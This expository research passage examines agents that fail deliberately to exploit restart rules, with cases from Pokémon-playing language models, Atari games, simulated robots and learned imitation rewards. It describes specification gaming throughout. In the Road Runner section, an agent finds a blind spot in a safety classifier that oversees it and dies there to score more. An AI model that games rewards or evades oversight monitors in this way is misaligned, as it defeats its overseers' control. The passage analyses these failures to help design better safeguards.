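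Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed the game in a separate project, used a similar strategy. Google's technical report on the model, quoted in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, describes the "black-out" strategy as making every Pokémon faint, and losing half the player's money, to reach the nearest Pokémon Center "instead of attempting to leave".

Google's team attributes this to what they call context poisoning. Gemini kept a running list of goals, and when a false statement got into the list, the model could spend a long time pursuing something impossible. For example, it spent many hours looking for tea to give to a thirsty guard, but the tea exists only in a later remake of the game. In the original, the guard wants a drink from a vending machine. The team also found that once Gemini's record of the game grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (the small units of text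 a language model processes), it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans, which could keep a bad strategy going long after the mistake that started it.

It was Claude that got confused about Route 4 and had the run of at least eight blackouts, while the term "context poisoning" comes from Google's account of Gemini. Both models were relying on false notes they had written themselves.

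Claude finished Pokémon Red in 2026, after more than a year of attempts with successive models. Asked for memorable moments from those attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 listed the blackouts at Mt. Moon and Claude's repeated use of Dig, a move that took it back to the cave entrance. Dig gets the player out without losing battles or money. If the list is accurate, the appeal of blacking out was probably the trip out of the cave, which Claude could also get without losing. However, a model's own list of highlights is weak evidence, and it does not show how often the newer versions blacked out on purpose. An account of the successful run attributes the improvement to gradual gains in memory and spatial reasoning, and to better tools.

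### Real and imagined advantages

PlayFun and Claude both failed on purpose so that the game would move them, but they reached that choice differently. PlayFun ran the game forward past Bub's death and compared the results. Bub did reappear in the corner, and the objective did rate that position highly. Any error was in the objective, which Murphy's software had extracted from his recording.

Claude could not try out a blackout and then undo it, so it predicted the result from its notes, which were wrong. In the inequality from the previous section, Claude overestimated V_next because it thought the Pokémon Center lay beyond the cave, and it underestimated V_continue because it thought that walking on through Mt. Moon would take it backwards. If the Center had been where Claude thought it was, giving up half its money to skip a difficult cave might have been sensible.

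The blackouts therefore fit only part of the earlier definition of deliberate failure. Claude caused them on purpose, but they left it worse off than continuing would have. The strategy persisted because Claude kept reading its own file, not because a reward reinforced it, since nobody was training the model during the stream.

The two kinds of case call for different remedies. If dying takes Bub somewhere useful, the designer can change where he reappears or make the objective count his lives. Such a change would have done little for Claude, because blacking out gave it no real advantage. A larger fine might not have deterred it either, as long as it thought blacking out would get it past Mt. Moon. Claude needed an accurate map or a reliable check on its notes. The end of the loop supports this reading, because Claude went through the cave after the critic's correction, although the rules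 for blacking out had not changed.

The evidence of intent also differs. Murphy had to infer why PlayFun let Bub die, using his knowledge of the program and what he saw when it played. Claude wrote that it intended to lose a battle so that the game would return it to a Pokémon Center. The strategy file and the repeated defeats are consistent with this reasoning, which is useful support because a language model's written reasoning does not always reveal what caused its behaviour.

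A blackout can also be a sensible shortcut, such as when a player deep in a cave wants to return to town and does not mind losing the money. Simply counting blackouts would therefore mix these shortcuts with errors like Claude's.

### What collections of examples can show

One well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour exists. Murphy described a likely example of losing a life being the best policy four years before Roderick and colleagues doubted that it could be. A good case report can also explain how the behaviour arises, as Murphy's does by describing PlayFun's objective and search method.

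Case reports are much less useful for estimating how common the behaviour is. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes specification gaming as "extremely common" among AI systems and refers readers to a collection of around 70 examples. Those examples cannot establish the claim, though it may be true, without some idea of how many systems people have trained and examined. They could be a small fraction of the total, if researchers rarely write up such failures, or most of the striking cases from many thousands of projects.

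Krakovna did not select her examples to answer that question. She combined several existing lists, invited readers to submit more, and included only behaviour that was clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. This makes the list useful for teaching and for finding cases to study, but it leaves out ambiguous failures and agents that could have benefited from a restart but never discovered how.

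Entertaining stories also spread more widely. The simulated wolf became famous on Chinese social media because people saw their own exhaustion in an animal that would rather hit a rock than keep chasing sheep. One commenter compared the wolves to temporary workers and the sheep to promotions those workers would never get. A report that the wolf needed more training would probably not have attracted as much attention.

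Readers learn of many of these cases second- or third-hand. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that’s by cheating* (2018) relays a New Scientist report about a program that learned Atari games by making random changes to its strategy and keeping those that worked. In Q*bert, the program found that "carefully planned suicide" helped it progress. Summaries like this are a good reason to look for the original research, but a count based on them could include the same experiment twice. They can also easily lose the details of the restart rule, which determine whether dying was worthwhile.

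Murphy's paper is unusual in covering all seven games he tried. In three of them, he suspected that the program was dying because the penalty for it was small. Including the other four makes the paper more informative than three isolated anecdotes. It still cannot show how often programs do this in general, because the results come from one program playing a few games that its author chose, and they depend on his interpretation of its deaths.

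A better way to measure the frequency of a hack is to give systems the opportunity and count how often they take it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) does this in several test environments. In one, a language model acts as a customer-service agent and is told to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. Some simulated customers are friendly and others are hostile. A model that withholds the link from hostile customers avoids bad ratings, much as a program can avoid a recorded loss by crashing when it is about to lose.

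The researchers subtract the share of friendly customers who get no link from the share of hostile customers who get none, and count any negative result as zero. A model that omits the link in 30% of hostile conversations and 10% of friendly ones scores 20 percentage points. The subtraction matters because a model that omits the link by mistake would do so with both kinds of customer.

Researchers could measure deliberate failure by comparing how often agents fail in two versions of a game that differ only in whether failing leads to a useful restart.

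## Experiments on deliberate death in Atari games

In the Atari game Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment. The player controls a bird that Wile E. Coyote chases through a desert. According to the rules in *OCAtari* (2023), the bird scores points by eating seeds and steel shot and by destroying the coyote. It starts with three lives and loses one when, for example, the coyote catches it, a truck hits it or it falls off a cliff.

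*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes how agents exploit the restart rules in the Atari game Road Runner. An agent that dies at a precise time repeats part of level 1, where it earns more points than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. These deaths probably don't result from a lack of skill, because on level 1 the bird can easily avoid the coyote by running away.

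The incentive is the same as in the earlier two-level example, except that each repeat uses up a life. Running out of lives sooner has little influence on the agent because Saunders and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a point 500 steps away count for less than 1% of a point now. They call the exploit a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy make it worse even though a better policy exists.

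Two other papers mention the exploit without explaining how it works. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) lists Road Runner among eight Atari games in which simple random exploration finds a "score exploit", a way to maximize the score without achieving the game's stated objective. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner with an exploit very unlike human play. The best human demonstration in that paper scored 20,200 points.

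### A human overseer and a classifier

Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could learn a game without ever making a catastrophic mistake. They defined a catastrophe as dying on level 1 in Road Runner, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, and shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders.

For the first 4.5 hours of training, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose an action that would cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of the game's reward. The team then trained a neural network classifier to imitate the researcher's decisions about which actions to block. The classifier replaced the researcher for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed. To avoid missing catastrophes, the team set it to block actions even on weak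 evidence of danger, so it also blocked some harmless ones.

The classifier blocked every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, but an early version failed in Road Runner. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the classifier was still blocking the usual exploit, but the agent had found another. It moved along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it.

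The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the classifier, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from one death in 500 frames to one in 10,000. Without any oversight, the rate was one in 200.

Saunders and colleagues presume that the classifier failed in the corner because the corner looked unlike the bird's usual positions. The improvement after they corrected the labels suggests that mistakes in the training data also contributed.

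### How training finds gaps in a guard

The human overseer watched the agent only early in its training. The exploit becomes worthwhile only once the agent has reached level 2, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching until then would have taken orders of magnitude more human labour. The classifier therefore learned from the agent's early mistakes, but later had to stop it from dying on purpose.

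If the classifier blocks a fatal move, the agent receives a penalty and stays where it is, but if the classifier misses one, the agent still returns to level 1 and scores more points. Even if the agent has no information about the classifier, random exploration eventually produces a miss, and training then makes the agent repeat it. A classifier that recognises 999 out of 1,000 ways of dying can therefore still fail badly if the agent can keep using the remaining one. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

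The late deaths were probably deliberate. Death rates had also jumped a few times earlier in training, but reward tended to be lower then, so the researchers attributed the earlier deaths to classifier failures that the agent was not exploiting. An agent is also unlikely to travel to a corner by accident and wait there for an enemy it could outrun. A more direct test would have been to retrain the agent in a version of the game where a death on level 2 restarts level 2.

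Pong does not reward an agent for entering the forbidden zone, but the zone is also much easier to recognise than the many ways of dying in Road Runner, so comparing the games cannot show how much of the failure was due to the incentive. Saunders and colleagues tested the Pong classifier on an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the zone, and it still blocked every attempt. A classifier can therefore stop an agent that keeps trying, at least when the forbidden event is simple. If the incentive remains, training will reinforce any behaviour that gets past the classifier, and the agent's chance of finding such behaviour depends on how reliably the classifier recognises every form of the forbidden event.

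### Punishing deaths without blocking them

Saunders and colleagues ran a comparison experiment in which a human blocked fatal actions only at the start. After that, the agent could die but received a large penalty each time. In Road Runner, the penalty was 15,000 points larger than the best score the researchers' agents had achieved without oversight. This should have made dying a bad choice, by the same reasoning as the penalty bound in the section on when failing is the best policy.

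The agent died far less often than one with no oversight, but its death rate did not appear to approach zero. The score exploit is unlikely to explain the remaining deaths, because the penalty outweighed anything the agent could expect to gain. At random times, the agent got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly, and its reward plunged. This looks like a failure of learning rather than a deliberate strategy.

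One possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on new experience. An agent that avoids a mistake stops seeing examples of it, so its estimate of how bad the mistake is can drift until it makes the mistake again.

Saunders and colleagues tested this explanation in Pong by counting how often the guarded agent tried to enter the forbidden zone. They compared agents that were still learning with agents whose learning they had switched off. They also compared drawing actions at random according to the policy's probabilities with always taking the most probable action.

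| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode with learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

While the agent was learning, attempts became more frequent when it always took the most probable action, which should have reduced them if random choices were the cause. Switching off learning reduced the attempts whether the agent chose actions randomly or always took the most probable one. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a forbidden action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

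These results are good evidence of forgetting in Pong, but Saunders and colleagues did not repeat the test in Road Runner. Forgetting may have caused the deaths there too, or the huge penalty itself may have disrupted learning. The researchers note that deep reinforcement learning algorithms can have trouble with rewards of extreme size.

Blocking has an advantage here because the classifier keeps working even when the agent forgets. The guarded agents also appeared to learn faster than the punished ones and reached much higher scores.

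### Why clipping rules out a large penalty

Saunders and colleagues could not use such a large penalty in Space Invaders. Their agent for that game used Double DQN, a variant of DQN, with every reward clipped to +1 or −1. Castro (2025) explains in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that clipping lets researchers use the same training settings for all Atari games, even though scores vary widely between them.

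Clipping limits any penalty to 1 point, but the rewards that follow a death can add up to much more. Suppose that dying lets an agent collect five extra rewards of 1 point each within the next 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, these are worth at least 5 × 0.99²⁰ = 4.09 points at the time of death, about four times the largest penalty.

Clipping also removes differences in size between positive rewards. Hester and colleagues give an example from Private Eye, where DQN receives the same clipped reward for actions worth 25,000 points as for actions worth 10.

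Hester and colleagues replaced clipping with a logarithmic scale:

agent's reward = sign(r) × log(1 + |r|)

Here r is the reward in the game. Larger rewards still count for more, but the scale compresses the differences between them. A penalty of 10,000 points has slightly less weight than two rewards of 100 points each, so a logarithmic scale also makes deliberate deaths hard to deter.

Clipping did not cause the Road Runner exploit that Saunders and colleagues observed, because they divided all of that agent's rewards by 100 instead of clipping them. This scaling does not change which policy is best.

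### Ending the episode at each lost life

A designer could remove the incentive to die in Road Runner by treating each lost life as the end of the episode, so that the points from repeating level 1 no longer count. Because the score never goes down, dying would then have no advantage over playing on.

Saunders and colleagues state whether training episodes ended at a lost life or at game over for their Space Invaders agent, but not for their Road Runner agent. The Road Runner agent's episodes probably ran until game over, because otherwise it would have gained nothing from repeating level 1. The researchers also chose the penalty in the comparison experiment to outweigh any reward after a death, which makes sense only if such rewards counted.

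Ending an episode at a failure can be a severe punishment in itself. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an existing policy using an extra reward based on when an expert had to intervene. When each intervention also ended the episode, the policy learned to avoid interventions even with the extra reward set to zero, but its success rate on the task collapsed. The researchers therefore treated interventions as truncations.

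Bellemare and colleagues found anecdotally that ending episodes when a life is lost helped agents achieve high scores in some Atari games but harmed them in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores rooms full of traps. They explain that losing a life in that game is very different from starting a new episode. Their scores do not establish the size of the effect, because the paper reports the same average, 142.50, for training with the life-loss signal in one place and for training without it in another.

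Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only at game over, but they acknowledge that agents then often have difficulty learning the significance of losing a life. They still question whether the life-loss signal is useful. They also note that DQN's test episodes continued until game over, while its training episodes did not. An agent trained this way learns to maximize its score within one life, but researchers judge it on the whole game. In Road Runner, it could therefore appear worse than an agent that dies on purpose to repeat level 1, because the official score includes the points from the repeats.

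Researchers still disagree about whether to end an episode when the agent loses a life. Castro found that doing so can greatly change DQN's results. The option is off by default in the libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium but on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, so researchers who keep the defaults may be training on different tasks without realising it.

*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) follows the recommendation of Machado and colleagues and also clips rewards to between −1 and 1. Under this setup, an agent can learn that dying increases its reward, but a designer cannot correct this with a large penalty because clipping would reduce the penalty to −1.

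*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the opposite approach and says that life-loss information is commonly used to help estimate values. The researchers trained agents to fight bosses in the video game Hollow Knight and recorded a termination each time an enemy hit the player, although the fight continued. Agents performed significantly better than under earlier reward schemes. The new scheme also gave 1 point for each hit on an enemy, so the improvement may not be due to the terminations alone.

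An end-of-episode signal can also help an agent learn for reasons unrelated to death. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) hid this signal from agents playing Catch, a game with a paddle and a ball, but let the game reset as usual. The normalized score of A2C, an algorithm closely related to the one Saunders and colleagues used in Road Runner, fell from 0.996 to 0.0007. It recovered to 0.992 when A2C was given an artificial signal every 29 steps. This result comes from one configuration of one algorithm, but it suggests that frequent endings can make learning easier even when they do not discourage any particular behaviour.

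Some newer tests do not use lives to decide when a run ends. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models, which process both images and text, play 20 Atari games without training on them. Each run lasted 30 seconds of game time, and the software immediately restarted any game that ended early. The model received a text message whenever it lost a life.

Fu and colleagues chose a fixed period because, when the number of lives determined how long a run lasted, even a short instruction to survive could change both the length and the score. A fixed period removes this effect, but it can also make dying less harmful to the score. If points from before and after a restart both count, a model that loses its last life gives up only its current position. It would then score more by dying whenever restarting would earn more points in the remaining time than playing on.

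## Experiments on resets in simulated robots

With simulated robots, researchers can test the effect of a reset rule more directly by training the same algorithm on the same robot twice, counting the rewards after a reset in one version and ignoring them in the other, and comparing how often the robot falls in each version. The Road Runner experiments did not compare different restart rules, so the researchers had to infer why their agents died.

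### Falling as time runs out

Earlier experiments had shown that the end of an episode can make a fall worthwhile. Pardo and colleagues illustrated this with a two-state task they call the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. It can never leave state B, and it loses 1 point for each further step there. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps.

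An agent that jumps on the last step gains 1 point and incurs no penalty. Jumping one step earlier gives a total of 0, and jumping two steps earlier gives a total of −1. The best policy is therefore to wait in A and jump on the last step, but an agent can learn this only if it knows how much time remains. Otherwise, the best it can do is stay in A.

The jump is worthwhile only because the episode ends. If the task continued forever with γ = 0.99, state B would have a value of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, and the jump would have a value of 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98.

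The hopper's final lunge, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish", increases its reward for the same reason. They trained the hopper on 300-step episodes with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm.

Their remedy for tasks without a natural time limit is partial-episode bootstrapping. When the time limit arrives k steps after state s, the learner treats the value of s as

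V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏV(s_k)

Here s_k is the state at the cutoff. If the robot is about to fall, V(s_k) is low, which removes the incentive to lunge.

This method produced the hopper that kept going for a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In another test, Pardo and colleagues trained hoppers and two-legged walkers on 300-step episodes. Partial-episode bootstrapping clearly outperformed standard PPO, even when standard PPO trained on 1,000-step episodes. *Learning to Locomote* confirmed the benefit with a different algorithm, TD3. The improvement was especially large for the four-legged Ant and the running HalfCheetah, which often reached the time limit.

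In partial-episode bootstrapping, the learner never trains on the jump from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. The software can therefore reset the robot at a time limit without rewarding the learner for the new starting position. Wan and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the learner treats this jump as an ordinary move.

### Counting the rewards after a fall

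Wan and colleagues used five MuJoCo tasks in which a robot must move forward as fast as possible: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and the two-legged Walker2d. They removed the time limits but kept the automatic resets for robots that were about to fall or had flipped over. They also added such a reset to HalfCheetah, which normally has none. The robot lost 10 points for each reset.

The researchers tested four algorithms: PPO, TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), on which TD3 is based. They trained each algorithm on a continuing version of each task and on an episodic version, which ignored rewards after a reset. Each combination had ten training runs of 3 million steps. The researchers then ran the trained policies for 10,000 steps in the continuing version and recorded the average reward per step and the number of resets.

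The difference was clearest in Humanoid:

| Algorithm | Reward per step, later rewards counted | Reward per step, later rewards ignored | Resets, later rewards counted | Resets, later rewards ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 6.12 | 5.68 | 330.9 | 43.6 |
| TD3 | 7.92 | 5.67 | 111.6 | 0.4 |
| SAC | 8.01 | 6.16 | 163.5 | 1.4 |
| PPO | 7.65 | 5.30 | 171.5 | 66.0 |

A policy that moves at random earns about 4.6 points per step in this task. SAC's gain over that baseline more than doubled when later rewards counted.

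A fall loses an agent far more reward in the episodic version than in the continuing one. With γ = 0.99, one of the two discount factors the researchers tried, a reward of 6.16 per step forever is worth 616 points. An episodic agent that falls loses roughly that amount, while a continuing agent loses 10 points and some speed as it gets going again. For the SAC humanoid, the penalties came to only 0.16 points per step. The penalty would have had to exceed 100 points per fall for the more careful of its two policies to score higher.

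The other tasks gave less consistent results. Counting later rewards raised the reward rate in 16 of the 20 combinations of robot and algorithm and increased resets in 13, but it did both in only 10. In HalfCheetah, all four algorithms reset less often when later rewards counted, although resets were rare in both versions. DDPG and TD3 also reset slightly less often in Ant, as did DDPG in Hopper.

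In three combinations, counting later rewards led to more resets and less reward. For example, Walker2d trained with PPO reset 74.0 times instead of 10.2, and its reward rate fell from 5.14 to 4.52. Training on the continuing version can also improve a policy without changing how often the robot falls. Ant trained with DDPG reset about 20 times in both versions, but earned 7.24 points per step when later rewards counted and −0.42 when they did not.

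### The same comparison in Atari games

Wan and colleagues repeated the comparison on six Atari games with DQN, SAC and PPO, training each for 5 million steps. The agent lost 1 point each time it lost a life, and the game reset when no lives were left. All other rewards were −1, 0 or 1.

Agents trained with later rewards counted had a higher reward rate in 17 of the 18 combinations and more resets in 15. The largest difference in reward for DQN was in Seaquest, where the reward rate rose from 0.0455 to 0.0847 points per step and the number of resets rose from 10.6 to 24.8. But in Breakout, SAC had fewer resets when later rewards counted (64.2) than when they did not (202.8).

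A reset in Atari does not always follow a failure. In Pong, a game ends when either side reaches 21 points, so more resets can mean that an agent is winning faster. DQN finished five games and earned about 101 points in 10,000 steps, so it won by about 20 points per game.

In the other games, a high count could reflect riskier play or a benefit from returning to an easy opening level, as in Road Runner. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know where in the game the agents died and how many points they scored immediately after restarting.

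### Raising the reset cost

In another experiment, Wan and colleagues trained the robots with reset costs of 1 and 100. They left the cost out of the reported reward rates so that the numbers would be comparable. In Humanoid, the results were as follows:

| Algorithm | Reward per step, cost 1 | Reward per step, cost 100 | Resets, cost 1 | Resets, cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 7.76 | 7.47 | 337.8 | 75.6 |
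| TD3 | 6.21 | 7.78 | 274.6 | 5.5 |
| SAC | 7.64 | 7.61 | 215.3 | 2.2 |
| PPO | 7.66 | 6.28 | 201.7 | 111.8 |

The higher penalty almost eliminated SAC's falls without noticeably reducing its reward. Across the five robots, resets became less frequent in 15 of the 20 combinations of algorithm and robot. They became more frequent for DDPG in Ant, for TD3 in HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and for SAC in Walker2d. The Walker2d average rose from 76.4 to 197.8, but the standard errors were 69 and 133, so a few unusual runs could explain the increase.

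Agents were trained at reset costs of 1 and 100. In 17 of the 20 combinations of algorithm and environment, one of the two policies scores higher at both costs after subtracting them from the average rewards, so the other agent did not find the best policy for its reset cost. In the other three combinations (SAC in Humanoid, and DDPG in Humanoid and Hopper), each policy scores higher at the cost it was trained with.

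TD3's humanoid, for example, learned a policy that fell often and earned 6.21 points per step when the penalty for falling was 1 point. The policy it learned with a penalty of 100 would have earned about 7.78 under the same rules. With PPO, the policy trained with the lower penalty scores higher even when each fall loses 100 points, by 5.64 to 5.16. Some of the 17 differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the agents maximized a discounted return rather than the average reward. But the number of falls clearly depended on which policy training happened to find, not just on the penalty for falling.

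Wan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They describe the reset cost as both part of the problem and a setting that designers need to tune to help the algorithm find a good policy. They leave open how to choose its value.

Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, found less sensitivity. Their algorithm, ATRPO, maximizes the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted return. In a task with resets, that average is

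average reward = average reward without the reset cost − reset cost × resets per step

Changing the reset cost made little difference to ATRPO's performance in most cases, although costs of 200 and 500 harmed it in Humanoid. Wan and colleagues' results may differ because all four of their algorithms used discounting.

*RVI-SAC* (2024) describes another average-reward algorithm and notes that the best reset cost is generally not obvious. The designer therefore chooses a target frequency of resets, and the algorithm adjusts the cost to meet it. A target for how often the robot may fall is easier to interpret than a number of points to deduct for each fall.

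### Seeking falls or tolerating them

Wan and colleagues suggest that the falls were a side effect of aggressive movement. But they write in their conclusion that the policies "exploit frequent resetting", which suggests that the robots learned to fall because falling led to a reset.

Tolerance of falls is plausible because a reset returns the robot to a standing start, which is a worse position than running well. By the condition for deliberate failure, a robot that is running well therefore has no reason to fall deliberately. SAC's results at the higher reset cost also show that a humanoid can earn about as much reward while hardly ever falling.

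A reset may still benefit a robot that has started to stumble, if being put back on its feet is faster than regaining its balance. The fall itself may also earn reward, because a robot that throws itself forward briefly moves fast. If the penalty for a reset is only 10 points, the move may be worth repeating. *Learning to Locomote* varied the bonus that a simulated two-legged walker received for staying upright, and reports that too small a bonus leads to a policy of falling forward, while too large a bonus leads to standing still.

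The SAC humanoid's falls could fit such a routine. When later rewards counted, it reset about once every 61 steps, or roughly once per second of simulated time. The standard error across the ten runs was 2.8 resets per 10,000 steps, so all the runs had similar reset rates. The rate of accidental falls might vary more between runs, but ten robots that learned the same risky way of running could also fall at similar rates.

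Lack of skill probably contributed too. Wan and colleagues tested reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward to make the differences between states easier to learn. In Humanoid with automatic resets, centering increased the average reward earned during training, measured relative to random behaviour, by 13% to 110%. Without centering, the algorithms were therefore learning more slowly than they could have, and better training might have prevented some of their falls.

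The corridor game test proposed earlier returns the character to the start without restoring the coin. This test is difficult to apply to a simulated robot because being upright at the start may be the whole benefit of a reset.

In a better test, researchers could save the simulated robot's position and speed at several moments before each fall, then reload each state and hand control to a more careful policy, such as one trained with a reset cost of 100. They would compare the return from each state when the careful policy takes over with the return when the original policy continues, using the original reset cost for both.

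If the careful policy avoids the fall and earns more reward, the original policy made a mistake. If it avoids the fall but earns less because recovering takes too long, falling was the better choice. If the robot can no longer recover, the researchers would need to examine the earlier move that put it in danger. If that move increased its speed enough to justify the risk, this would indicate a tolerated fall. A video could also show whether the robot was running normally or throwing itself forward before it fell.

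### Letting the agent choose when to reset

Wan and colleagues also removed the automatic resets from the same five tasks and let the agent set the probability of a reset on each step, because the agent's behavior can show more about the value of a restart if it does not have to fall to get one. The agent can then avoid unnecessary resets and still request one when it cannot get up, which in principle should allow higher rewards.

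In many cases, the agents earned about as much as they had with automatic resets. PPO did better in HalfCheetah and Ant, although it reset more often. In Ant, it reset 66.6 times in 10,000 steps instead of 7.9. But in Humanoid, all four algorithms did considerably worse. DDPG's final policy earned 4.10 points per step, less than random movement earned with automatic resets. It reset about 3,120 times, or once every three steps, which gave the robot hardly any time to start walking.

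Agents that reset this often were not necessarily exploiting anything, since DDPG's humanoid would have earned more by resetting less. The researchers had to adjust the algorithms because even a small random change to the reset probability strongly affects behaviour. With its usual exploration setting, SAC still reset very frequently at the end of training. An agent choosing the probability uniformly at random would reset on half of all steps, so the researchers used much lower probabilities during the initial period of random behaviour.

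Removing the automatic resets also made the tasks harder to learn. A robot could spend time lying on the ground, and it had to learn to recognise positions it could not recover from. Some agents were still improving when training ended, so more training might have reduced the gap.

### What training loses without resets

Removing resets would close the loophole, but random resets generally helped Wan and colleagues' robots learn, some much more than others. Measured from random behaviour, random resets improved SAC's reward by 1,384% in Swimmer, 201% in HumanoidStandup and 150% in a modified Ant that could recover after flipping over. With PPO, the improvements were only 9%, 13% and 34%, respectively.

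Resets helped little in two robot-arm tasks: Reacher, in which the arm must reach a target, and Pusher, in which it must push an object to one. The largest improvement in either task was 5.5%. Both tasks moved the target or object to a new random position every 50 or 100 steps, which may have provided some of the variety that resets bring elsewhere. The comparison slightly favours resets, because the researchers compared one version without them to the best of three versions with different reset probabilities. This bias is unlikely to explain an improvement of several hundred percent.

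Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, used simpler environments to study why resets help. In one, an agent had to find a goal 40 steps from its starting square on a 120-by-120 grid, with no reward anywhere else. Before each action, the software returned the agent to the start with a fixed probability, but the agent kept everything it had learned.

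Learning was fastest with a moderate reset rate. Resets cut short long detours, so the agent reached the goal more often in the same number of steps, but very frequent resets stopped it from getting there. Resets helped the learning agent more than a random walker that never learned, so faster searching could not account for the whole benefit.

The rest came from how the agent learned from each success. At first, only the squares next to the goal acquired a value, and further visits to the goal spread that value back towards the start. When resets removed long, indirect routes, the value reached the start after fewer visits.

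In a second grid task, wind could blow the agent off a cliff. At high reset rates, resets slowed the random walker but still helped the agent learn. Falling off the cliff also returned the agent to the start, but unlike a random reset, a fall counted as an ordinary move in the learner's calculations. Falling was not a useful shortcut because it lost the agent 100 points, while reaching the goal earned only 10.

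Zhou and colleagues designed their random resets to leave the best policy unchanged. The agent could not influence when resets happened, and the learner did not update any values from the jump back to the start. Resets can therefore help an agent learn without giving it a reason to fail. They contrast this with changing the discount factor, which altered the best route past the cliff without making learning faster.

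Resets do not always speed up learning. On a smaller grid of 60 by 60 squares, they slowed both the learning agent and the random walker. On the large grid, resetting at fixed intervals, as a time limit does, helped more than resetting at random times, but only within a narrower range of reset rates.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a neural-network agent on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to leave a valley. Random resets at moderate rates helped when the researchers made the valley harder to escape and gave a reward only at the goal. When the agent instead lost a point on every step, resets made little difference, and the highest reset rates slightly harmed performance. In the standard valley, resets did not help with either reward.

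Random resets are also a poor substitute for automatic ones when a robot cannot get up after a fall. With a reset probability of 1 in 1,000 per step, a fallen hopper would lie on the ground for about 1,000 steps on average. An automatic reset avoids this delay, but it also lets the robot trigger its own restart.

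## Learned reward functions that favour ending or prolonging an episode

When designers cannot write down a suitable reward, they can learn one from demonstrations or from people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward makes an agent favour short or long episodes, as explained in the section on when failing is the best policy. In a learned reward, that constant depends on the formula and the training data rather than on anyone's choice, and it can lead an agent to crash on purpose or to avoid finishing a task.

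In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a state and action came from an expert's demonstrations and not from the agent. The agent receives more reward when D is higher, so it learns to behave in ways that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016.

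### How the formula sets the sign

Researchers often use either −log(1 − D) or log D as the reward. Both increase with D, but because D lies between 0 and 1, the first is always positive and the second always negative. Suppose that the discriminator cannot tell the agent from the expert and outputs 0.5 on every step. Without discounting, the agent's return depends only on how long the episode lasts:

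| Reward formula | Reward per step | Return after 10 steps | Return after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.693 | 6.93 | 69.3 |
| log D | −0.693 | −6.93 | −69.3 |

The first formula encourages the agent to stay alive as long as possible, while the second encourages it to end the episode as soon as it can. Both incentives arise because the software assigns a value of zero to everything after the episode ends.

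Imitating the expert more closely does not always make up for the difference in episode length. Under the positive formula, ten steps at D = 0.9 earn 23.0 points, far less than 100 steps at D = 0.5. Under the negative formula, 100 steps at D = 0.9 lose 10.5 points, so an agent scores higher by imitating the expert less closely and ending the episode after ten steps.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a positive reward makes an agent delay reaching the goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The backward move earns almost no reward because it never appears in the demonstrations. The discriminator outputs 1/2 for the move from state 1 to state 2 and 2/3 for the move to the goal, so these moves earn rewards of 0.69 and 1.10. With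 a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the detour has a return of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the direct route.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider a simplified discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and nothing for any other. They calculate that looping forever just before the goal gives a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.62.

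### Rewarding the time after the ending

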